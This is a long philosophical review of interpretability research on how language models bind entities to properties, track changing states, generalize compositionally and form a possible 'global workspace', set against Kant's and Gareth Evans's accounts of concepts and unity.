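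In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how a model could use ordering IDs. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model might be asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers propose that it answers using "lookbacks", in which it makes two copies of some reference information. It stores one copy, the address, next to information it may need later, and places the other, the pointer, at a later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the information next to the address.

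The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla. In the first, it uses the IDs for "second character" and "second object" to find the token "coffee", where it has stored the same two IDs, and retrieves the ID "second drink". In the second, it uses "second drink" to find the same token again and retrieves the word "coffee". Storing information this way makes sense because the model has no information about which question will follow when it processes the story.

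Prakash and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct with pairs of stories. In one pair, the correct answer for the first story was "coffee", which was not the first drink mentioned. The second story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, so that its correct answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the second story into a run on the first. When they copied from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea". When they copied from a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, it answered "beer", the first drink in the first story. At those layers the activations evidently carried something like "the first drink", which the model had yet to turn into a word.

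A story can also say that one character sees what the other is doing. Prakash and colleagues found that in that case the model uses another lookback to retrieve information about the observed character when it answers a question about the observer.

### Longer lists

These stories have two characters each. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses lists of up to 20 groups and finds that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of a list. It distinguishes three ways a model could retrieve an answer and uses pairs of texts for which each way leads to a different word.

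| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the final token's activations from the other text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If these activations carry "the second pair", the model will answer "jam" (the positional mechanism). If they carry "whatever goes with Ann", it will answer "ale" (the lexical mechanism). If they carry a pointer to the word "pie" itself, it will answer "pie" (the reflexive mechanism).

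The reflexive mechanism is useful, even though the model would seem to need the answer before it could point to it. It helps because tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", nothing about tea can be stored at "Tim", so a model asked who loves tea can't find Tim by searching for a name that has tea stored with it. But the token "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim".

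To check that they weren't copying the finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other text so that its answer was "cod", a word that wasn't in the original text. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied activations from the same layer, but it did when they copied them from the next layer. The earlier activations must have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

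In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. For middle groups, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism if the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism if it came first. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the probabilities of one of these models, Gemma-2-2b, with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with only a sharp positional signal scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

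Gur-Arieh and colleagues also traced how the information needed for the answer reaches the final token, by blocking attention between tokens. When they stopped the final token from attending to the word the question asks about, such as "medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?", accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the next token lowered accuracy to 8%. The information therefore passes mainly through the words of the question.

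A second block affected the two remaining mechanisms differently. For answers that relied on the reflexive mechanism, preventing the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and to the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For answers that relied on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when the question word could not attend to any entity in the list. This makes sense because the lexical mechanism searches by a word that is already in the question, while the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that the model has to fetch from the text.

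The lexical mechanism doesn't need labels for individuals, because it can match "Ann" in the question with "Ann" in the text. Correct answers about people in the middle of a long list are therefore weak evidence that the model tells individuals apart. If the list contained two people called Ann, matching the name wouldn't be enough to distinguish them.

### Two people on one token

Models could also store information about several people on the same token. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B with 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character implying one trait, such as bravery or patience. The paper trained a probe on the activations at the full stops. The probe could learn several codes for the same trait and select the one that fitted. The paper calls these codes slots, but they are sets of directions in the activations,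 unlike the separate stores in slot attention.

The probe predicted the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It used different codes for the two, with weights that had a correlation of only 0.11. So the full stop after a sentence about Bob can encode both that the current character is calm and that the previous character is brave.

The model uses the prior-entity slot only for some purposes, such as identifying who came after Alice in the story or detecting that two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. For questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", it uses only the current-entity slot, although a probe can also read the answer from the prior-entity slot.

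Some sentences seem to require two full bindings at once, as in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled with questions such as what Bob prepares (drinks), while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that newer models may have developed better ways of binding. Correct answers alone don't show what those ways are, but they are a reason not to assume that current models have the same limits as the older ones whose internals researchers have studied.

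When the text moves from Alice to Bob, Alice's trait passes from the current-entity slot to the prior-entity slot, and Bob's trait takes its place. The slots therefore differ from object files, which would each stay with one character. They work like the phrases "this one" and "the one before", which refer to different characters as the reader moves through the text.

### Why a network would learn such labels

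In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out when they develop codes that are independent of particular words. In the main task, a network saw an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a second example made of new words. After "dog cat dog", for instance, it should continue "sun moon" with "sun". Li and Webb swapped the average activations for role A and role B at one token and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

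The network never switched with a vocabulary of 50 words, switched 5% of the time with 100 words, and almost always switched with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%. When each word had played only one role in training, the rate was near zero, even though the network did well on ordinary test examples. It had apparently learned which words go in which role. The exchange still worked at least about 90% of the time after Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed important for such codes. They found the same signs in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention.

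Li and Webb report a similar result for a task that required binding entities to attributes. They found that the diversity of the training data, rather than the architecture, determined whether binding IDs emerged. This is plausible because a network that sees only a few names can memorise what tends to go with each, while one that keeps seeing new names needs a method that works for any name. Even the networks with small vocabularies eventually developed binding IDs when training continued long after they had learned the task. The networks in these experiments are small and their tasks artificial, so the results show what can produce binding IDs more clearly than what did produce them in large models.

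### When the contents change

A model may bind each object to its box correctly and still make mistakes when the contents change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B using texts that describe seven boxes and then give instructions to add, remove or move objects.

If a model kept an up-to-date record, its activations should encode where every object is, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 100 objects to predict which box, if any, it was in. A second set of probes predicted only whether each object was in the box the question named. Both sets used the activations at the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, for objects the text mentioned, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%.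 The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model processes the changes one at a time in successive layers. If it did, probes should find a box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the probes showed no such order. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question shows which box it is about.

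Because the probes were linear, these results alone wouldn't rule out a full record. How the models handle removal is better evidence. When a model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it puts what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag on the token "jar". The tag makes the model less likely to name a jar later, whichever box the question is about. Erasing the tag at the object's token brought the object back into the model's answers, but erasing it at the box's number didn't, even though probes could read the tag more accurately there.

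Tang and colleagues therefore predicted three kinds of error and tested each with 300 texts. The table shows how often the answer wrongly omitted the object.

| Text | Object the model should name | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | The hat in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| One pill is in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | The pill in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
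| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | The peach in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The pill example puts the case of the two identical cups into words. A model with a separate label for each pill would remove one and keep the other. CodeLlama-13B lost the second pill more than half the time, as if there were only one thing called "pill" to remove. The larger model did better but still failed about a quarter of the time.

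Erasing the tag corrected 73–74% of the errors about pills and 59–66% of those about hats. This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which correcting a state removes a mistake that the model made by itself. But the tag may not have been wrong. It may correctly indicate only that the text contains an instruction to remove a pill, and the mistake may come from how later layers apply the tag.

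Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In one of their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S then change places, and the question is what Box R contains. Oh and Demberg favour the explanation that the model keeps the original pairings, with ID 0 for R and the rabbit and ID 1 for S and the sock, and applies the swap only when the question comes, by replacing 0 with 1 and 1 with 0. It would then start from Box R's ID, 0, get 1, and retrieve the object that still has ID 1, the sock. If the model instead rewrote its record at the swap, Box R would already have the sock's ID when the question came.

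Copying activations between texts showed that information about the sock goes directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated state for Box R. Information about the two boxes instead goes through tokens after the swap instruction. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

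One group of these heads seems to work as a pointer. Oh and Demberg took the group's attention pattern from a text whose correct answer was the first object mentioned and copied it into the original text. The model's score for the original text's first object, the rabbit, rose by 6.79. In a control where the two texts differed only in their objects, the score for the other text's object rose by just 0.26. So the heads carried information about which position to attend to, but very little about which object was there.

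Oh and Demberg say that their findings agree with those of Tang and colleagues, and on the main question they do. Both groups found that models keep the original pairings and some information about each change, and combine them when a question requires it, rather than rewriting the whole scene each time something changes. The papers differ on how specific the information about each change is. A swap affects only the boxes it names, whereas a remove tag affects an object wherever it is. The tasks may explain this difference, because suppressing a word is enough to handle a removal as long as no two objects share a name, but it can't handle a swap.

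The Othello network, by contrast, could use the current board at almost every token. A model trained on ordinary text only occasionally has to predict what a box contains now, so keeping the answer ready helps it less often. A model that writes out its reasoning can also keep a record in its output. Once it has written "Box A now contains the ring", it can retrieve that pairing like any other. Tang and colleagues think such writing helps because the model then has to keep track over shorter stretches of text.

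A model that works out the answer late may still represent a lasting thing. A speaker could meet Strawson's requirement of reidentification by inferring, when asked, whether a cup is the same one. The pill cases are stronger evidence against such a representation, because in them the model loses track of one of two things of the same kind.

### A label for a thing, or for a place in the text?

There is a good case that a binding ID labels an individual. It is separate from the individual's features, and moving it moves the model's conclusions about that individual. It doesn't depend on a name either. Feng and Steinhardt tested texts about two people called Carol, one from Italy and the other from Japan, and exchanging their IDs still exchanged the answers almost perfectly. In this respect the ID resembles Pylyshyn's visual index.

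But the evidence about how IDs work suggests that they mark order of mention. Prakash and colleagues got the answer "beer" by copying activations that meant roughly "the first drink". Errors also follow order. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a positional signal for the middle of a list, the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted clustered around that position. The codes for A and B in Li and Webb's patterns are also exchangeable and independent of particular words, but they stand for roles in a pattern, which aren't individuals. So a code can be separable and movable without being a label for an individual.

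Feng and Steinhardt changed the code that marks each token's position, so that Alice's and Bob's activations appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. This shows that the model doesn't match people with countries by their current positions. It leaves open how the model assigned the IDs, so the order view could still be right. The activations already contained their IDs when the position code was changed, and if "first person mentioned" was part of what the model had stored at "Alice", changing the apparent position of Alice's activations wouldn't remove it.

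Even if the model assigned IDs by order, that wouldn't settle what the IDs stand for. A cloakroom attendant may number coats in the order they arrive, but each number still stands for a coat. The IDs are also the same in every text, but an ID could still refer to a particular person, just as a reader can use "the former" to refer to Alice. What an ID stands for depends on whether later uses of it follow the person or the place in the text. Most of these experiments can't distinguish the two because each person appears in only one place, as with the discs and squares in Othello.

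Models do have tags for things other than order. Steele and colleagues used texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a small set of directions that controls which of the two colours the model gives. Directions they trained on one kind of context, such as a belief or a story about the past, largely worked for the others. They also varied the order of the sentences to distinguish a tag for the context from a tag for whether it came first or second. If a model can tag a colour as belonging to the painting wherever the painting appears in the text, it could in principle tag a fact as belonging to Anna in the same way.

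### An experiment with two names

To separate the two views, an experimenter needs one person who appears in two places, preferably under two names so that the model can't just match words. Take this text:

"Anna owns a boat. The locksmith owns a horse. Carl owns a drum. Anna is the locksmith. The locksmith has a limp."

In a second version, the fourth sentence is "Anna knows the locksmith." The first version implies that Anna has a limp, and the second doesn't. A model that answers correctly for both has processed the fourth sentence correctly, but it might have applied that sentence only when asked, as models do with swaps. To check, the experimenter would take the activations at "limp" in the first version, copy only the part that carries the ID into a run on the second, and then ask who has a limp. A third version, with "Carl is the locksmith", would show whether any effect comes merely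 from the text containing a sentence about identity.

| Fourth sentence in the text copied from | If IDs label people | If IDs mark order of mention |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is the locksmith | Anna, instead of the locksmith or as well | The locksmith only |
| Carl is the locksmith | Carl, instead of the locksmith or as well | The locksmith only |
| Anna knows the locksmith | The locksmith only | The locksmith only |

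The limp has to come after the sentence saying that Anna is the locksmith. The model computes its activations at "boat" and "horse" before it reads that sentence, and nothing later in the text can change them. If the sentence came first, the experimenter could test the boat and the horse too. Comparing the two arrangements would show whether a model can merge two people it first treated as separate.

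A model that gives a result in the right-hand column might still treat Anna and the locksmith as one person, by keeping two IDs and connecting them whenever a question requires it. Each ID would then stand for something the text introduced, and the model would keep track of who is who through the way it combines the IDs. People may do something similar when they learn that two acquaintances are the same woman and, for a while, have to remind themselves that what they know about one is true of the other.

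The test sentences should also state plain facts rather than report beliefs. Steele and colleagues point out that replacing one name with another name for the same thing can make a true report of belief false. If Tom believes that the locksmith is rich, he may not believe that Anna is rich, since he may not know that she is the locksmith. A sentence about what Tom believes would still make a useful control, because a model that treated the two names as interchangeable would get it wrong.

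## Testing whether the network has concepts it can recombine and judge with

A system could pass all the tests so far and still have no concepts. For example, a kitchen robot might keep one record for a cup and another for a jug, and follow both as people move them around. The cup's record contains "chipped" and the jug's contains "full". But the robot learned to detect chips only in cups, so when someone chips the jug on the tap, the jug's record doesn't change. The robot also uses "chipped" only to decide to put the cup on a separate shelf. It doesn't conclude that the cup is damaged or that it could cut someone's lip.

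The robot is much like Kant's ox, which responds to its stall door without grasping that other stalls have doors too. Someone with the concept *chipped* could apply it to the jug as well as the cup and draw conclusions from it.

### Turning the generality constraint into a test

Gareth Evans's generality constraint implies that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. To test a network for this, an experimenter can train it on some pairs of things and properties and test it on the rest. Each thing and each property has to appear in several training pairs. If the network saw a cup only when it was chipped, it could not learn which part of the pattern was the cup and which was the chip.

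| | Chipped | Full | Hot | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | trained | held out | trained | trained |
| Jug | held out | trained | trained | trained |
| Pan | trained | trained | trained | held out |
| Bowl | trained | trained | held out | trained |

A network that meets the constraint should do about as well on the four held-out pairs as on the other twelve.

The constraint is about what someone can think, whether or not she believes it. A language model may assign a low probability to "The jug is chipped" because few jugs are chipped, not because it can't combine the two concepts. So the experimenter should tell the model that the jug is chipped and then ask a question whose answer depends on it, such as which things are unsafe to drink from.

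An average score can hide a complete failure on one property, which matters more than scattered errors. Suppose a larger test has ten things and twenty properties, with four held-out pairs for each property, and the network gets 76 of the 80 pairs right, or 95%. Four scattered errors may be lapses, but if all four involve "full", the network can't apply "full" to anything new, and by Gareth Evans's standard it doesn't have that concept.

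The test is too easy if each picture contains only one thing. The four detectors for red, blue, square and circle would respond correctly to a red square even if no red square had appeared in their training, because each works separately. A better picture would show a full cup beside a chipped jug. To describe it correctly, a network must both handle the new pairs and assign each property to the right thing.

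Nobody can check every pair of words in the training text of a large language model, so the cleanest experiments train smaller networks from scratch. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of training images separately from the variety of combinations in them. They found that variety, rather than the number of images itself, determined how well networks handled new combinations. Networks trained with enough variety represented an image as a sum of components, one for each concept. The pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP did better than chance but not perfectly on new combinations.

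Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more optimistic about size in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They found that larger networks trained on more data did learn to handle new combinations, provided that the training covered enough of the possible ones. In both papers, success depends on coverage, as it does in Li and Webb's work on binding IDs. A network that fails on new pairs may have been trained too narrowly, so its failure doesn't show that networks of its kind can't have concepts.

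The sums that Uselis and colleagues found explain how a network can handle a pair it has never seen. But a single sum for a whole image would be the same for scenes A and B, so it could not distinguish them any more than the four detectors could.

### Why "A is B" may not give "B is A"

Having concepts also involves drawing inferences, and one of the simplest is from "A is B" to "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reported that language models trained on the first statement often fail to learn the second. Models trained on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. With real people, GPT-4 answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but the reverse questions only 33% of the time.

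The invented facts are better evidence than the celebrity results. Text about celebrities mentions the celebrities far more often than their parents, so GPT-4 may have had less training on the parents' names. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

The failure concerns facts that a model learns in training. If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models can usually make the inference and answer in either direction. Training on the sentence mainly teaches a network what comes after "Uriah Hawthorne" and does little to change what it predicts after "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is".

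Wang and Sun (2025) offer a deeper explanation in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They argue that a network is in a different state when it reads a person's name than when it has to produce it. If so, no single state stands for Hawthorne in both roles, and a fact the network learns about him in one role isn't automatically available in the other. They also built a network that predicts activations, as V-JEPA does, and it learned to reverse facts without training on any reversed sentences.

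Most remedies change the training text instead. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) added copies of the text with the word order reversed but names left intact. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) had a model infer consequences from facts in its prompt and added those consequences to the training data.

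Both methods can improve the answers without giving the network a new ability. A model trained on a fact in both directions doesn't need to infer one from the other. An experimenter could test whether it can make that inference by training it on both directions for half the facts and one direction for the rest, then asking for the missing reversals. In the second method, though, the model does make the inference once, while the fact is in its prompt, and training then makes the result easier to recall. People also have to notice some consequences of what they know before they can readily recall those consequences.

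### From an autoencoder feature to a concept

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model might find a feature that is active on passages about toadstools, arsenic and snakebite. At that point, the researcher has found only a direction in the model's activations and some passages associated with it. People commonly call such a feature "the model's concept of poison", but this evidence doesn't establish that the model has that concept.

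In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) argues that feature labels often rest on assumptions nobody has established. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent nearly everything this way. Researchers who label features one at a time usually also assume that each direction has one meaning, which people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

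An autoencoder can divide the activations too finely. A network might need only six directions to represent three colours and three shapes, but a large autoencoder could learn nine, one for each combination. A direction for "red square" is like an undivided signal for "chipped cup", because its red part can't be combined with other shapes. So the network may have concepts that recombine even if the autoencoder's features don't.

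A direction's role can also depend on the sentence. In some small language models, Smith found directions that seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages that most strongly activated them suggested a narrower role. A researcher who labelled the directions from those passages would have missed what they did in the sentences Smith studied.

A network might use a concept without having a single state that represents it. A chess program that searches hundreds of moves ahead may prefer a move because of the whole search, without any single state containing its reasons. Similarly, a model could treat poisonous things correctly without having a direction for poison. Gareth Evans's constraint is about what a thinker can do, so failing to find a feature doesn't show that the concept is missing.

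In a reply to a reader, Smith says that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of directions would count against the strong hypothesis, but that people could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. A vaguer definition would make the hypothesis harder to refute, but also less useful to anyone who hopes to understand a model by listing its features.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines the claim that single units represent concepts. He says that part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, partly because what they learn on one task often helps with another. He thinks they probably also learn some concepts that people don't have,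 since tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. But he finds very weak evidence that single units represent concepts. Units that researchers have labelled with a concept often respond only weakly to its instances and don't play the concept's role in predictions.

An autoencoder's features are patterns across many units, so this doesn't count directly against them. They could still fail Freiesleben's two conditions, and meeting both would not be enough for Kant or Gareth Evans. The kitchen robot's "chipped" state would meet both if the test pictures contained only cups. Freiesleben deliberately leaves out how concepts combine, but he mentions the philosopher Florian Boge's idea of a "functional concept proxy", which plays a concept's role in inference in some contexts without capturing its relations to other concepts. The robot's state is at best a proxy of this kind.

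To show that the feature for poison belongs to a concept, the researcher would need to find that the network uses the same state in different contexts, when it draws inferences and when its mistakes are corrected.

| Use | What the researcher does | Result that suggests less than a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Across contexts | Removes the state from passages about mushrooms, snakes and paint | Only the answers about mushrooms change |
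| In inference | Adds the state for one of two jars, then asks which is safe to taste | The model mentions poison more often but still recommends that jar |
| Under correction | Says that one of two poisonous mushrooms is really a harmless lookalike | The model now treats both as harmless, or still treats both as poisonous |

The correction test is the hardest because it also requires binding. CodeLlama-13B might well fail it, since it often failed to track the second pill when the text removed only the first. A model could pass these tests for mushrooms and snakes but fail for radiation. It could still have some concept of poison because, as Freiesleben says of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, learning a concept comes in degrees.

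### One state behind many answers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports experiments close to the first two in the table. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

They looked for internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word. A small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer's activations at that token and at every later token t′. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

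J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t.

Combining J_ℓ with the step that converts final activations into word scores gave them one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space. Averaging across texts matters because a state might lead to the word "spider" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, while a state that raises the chance of "spider" across many texts is more likely to make the word generally available.

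One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the right new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

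Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first arrives at the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the result came from the direction for "spider" already containing some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also made the same swap in several questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. The model's top answer was the appropriate new one in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word's direction was weak before the swap.

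This is what one would expect if a single state for France contributes to many different judgements, at least in the successful trials. The failures are harder to interpret because the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it may miss the state a model uses for a number. The trials also did not test new pairs, since the training text must often have mentioned China together with its capital.

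Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how much a model does without these states. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these states. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when they inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

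The model can also break lines at about the right length without number words appearing in its J-space. They did appear there when the researchers asked it how long the line was. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't move the line break when the model was just writing. So the same network can respond to a property automatically in one task, much as the ox does, and draw explicit conclusions from it in another.

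These experiments are evidence that the model uses one state across contexts and in inference. They don't include the correction test, in which the model would have to stop applying a property to one thing while still applying it to another.

### A program built to Kant's specifications

Researchers usually look for concepts in networks that were not designed to have them. Richard Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, instead describes a program that he and his colleagues built according to Kant's account of how a mind interprets what it senses. The program is the fullest attempt so far to implement that account.

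The program receives a sequence of unlabeled sensor readings and has to find a theory that explains them. The theory consists of objects that persist, their initial properties and relations, and general rules for how these change. Richard Evans argues that predicting the next reading may be part of making sense of a sequence but isn't enough. The theory also has to satisfy conditions of unity, which he and his colleagues set out in *Making sense of sensory input* (2021).

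- A chain of relations has to connect every object to every other.
- Every property or relation has to figure in a constraint, such as that each thing is either on or off and never both.
- Everything that holds at one moment has to satisfy those constraints together.
- The rules have to connect each moment to the next, and whatever they don't change stays as it was.

Take an invented sequence from two lamps, each with a sensor.

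| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp a | on | off | off | on | off | off |
| Lamp b | off | on | off | off | on | off |

A suitable theory includes a third lamp, c, which has no sensor. The lamps form a ring, with b after a, c after b, and a after c. Only a is on at the start. The theory's two constraints are that every lamp is either on or off and that each lamp has exactly one lamp after it. Its one rule is that when a lamp is on, it goes off at the next moment and the lamp after it comes on. The theory explains all twelve readings. It also implies that c was on at moments 3 and 6, and predicts that a will be on at moment 7.

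A system could make the same prediction by storing two separate patterns, "on, off, off" for a and "off, on, off" for b. Nothing in those patterns connects the lamps, so they don't form the single world the conditions require. However, someone could meet the formal conditions by adding a relation that pairs a with b, giving it a constraint of its own and never using it in a rule. The lamps would then be formally connected but behave as separately as before. The program favours simple theories, which often excludes such additions, but not when one is the simplest way to meet the condition.

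Richard Evans and his colleagues tested the program on simple patterns of changing cells, rhythms and nursery tunes, puzzles that ask for the next item in a sequence, and problems with hidden objects or several kinds of sensor. It had to predict later readings and work out earlier and missing ones. They reported that it did much better than the neural networks they compared it with, and about as well as people on the sequence puzzles. The program needs very little data, which Evans attributes to the unity conditions because they rule out so many possible theories. A later version uses a neural network to turn raw input into a form the program can handle.

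The results show that at least part of Kant's account is definite enough to run on a computer, and that its conditions can help a system learn. They are weaker evidence that Kant was right about what experience requires, because the designers supplied the ideas of a lasting object and a general rule rather than leaving the program to discover them. The designers also had to choose among readings of Kant. On McLear's reading, an intuition is a relation to something actually present. Richard Evans treats intuitions as internal representations that don't guarantee that anything outside exists, partly because he can't see how to program the other view. That is a sensible engineering reason, but a reader of Kant could fairly reject it.

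The results also don't settle what trained networks do. They show that a system that meets the conditions can make sense of a sequence, but a system that predicts the sequence equally well may not meet them. To check, an experimenter could force lamp b to stay off at moment 2. Under the ring theory, c would then never come on, and a would stay off at moment 4. A network that had stored two separate patterns would still predict that a comes on then. The network would need some training on interrupted sequences, because otherwise it might have no basis for preferring either prediction.

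### One consciousness or many available states?

The program unites objects, properties and moments in one theory, but it has no counterpart to the single subject of Kant's "I think". Gurnee and colleagues' results bear more directly on this, although their question came from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, separate specialised processes do much of the brain's work, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can use.

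Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, replacing "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space changed the answer to "rugby". To test whether states outside the J-space could do the same, they divided the model's usual pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

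There is good evidence that some states are especially available for report and reasoning. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accept this but distinguish a set of available states from a unified stream. In a set, one state might be available because it helps with arithmetic and another because it helps with stories, and the two might have little influence on each other. States in a stream would affect which others become available, and shared mechanisms would carry their effects to the rest of the network. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues see some signs of a stream, such as attention heads that on average copy J-space directions better than others, but don't find them conclusive. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model, which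 helps because Anthropic was studying its own models.

Kant's account requires at least a stream of states, because states that merely coexist in one system are no more united than the sensations of two people, one who senses that something is round and another who senses that something is warm. It also requires the states to combine in an object, and current readings of the J-space give no evidence that they do. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these fit together. Likewise, a readout of "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" would fit both scene A and scene B. The model may store the combinations in some way the lens can't detect, but the lens itself provides evidence only of a list of concepts.

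The workspace may also have no definite subject. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space states in a model with only its initial training on text didn't seem to favour any one point of view. After the model was further trained as an assistant, the assistant's reactions began to appear in J-space even while the model was reading the user's message. When the model was told to suppress a thought and failed, the word "damn" sometimes appeared there. This looks like a rudimentary form of monitoring, but a recurring point of view isn't yet a single subject that combines all its states, since a novel can also keep to one character's point of view.

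Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, are more impressed by the likeness to the human brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they regard the J-space as a close functional counterpart of the brain's global workspace. But they note that a transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, and that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They conclude that Claude probably lacks any sense of being a continuing self.

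On Kant's standard, unlike theirs, someone who perceives a round, warm plate has to unite its features at that moment but doesn't need to remember yesterday. A model without lasting memory could in principle do this within a single conversation, because attention lets it retrieve earlier states. So, on Kant's standard, lacking a life story counts less against the model than failing to bring its present states into agreement.

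An experimenter could look for such a failure by repeating the Spanish swap and asking the model to name the language before continuing the passage. If it wrote "French" and then continued in Spanish, the experimenter would check whether it detected the conflict and withdrew either the label or the Spanish text.
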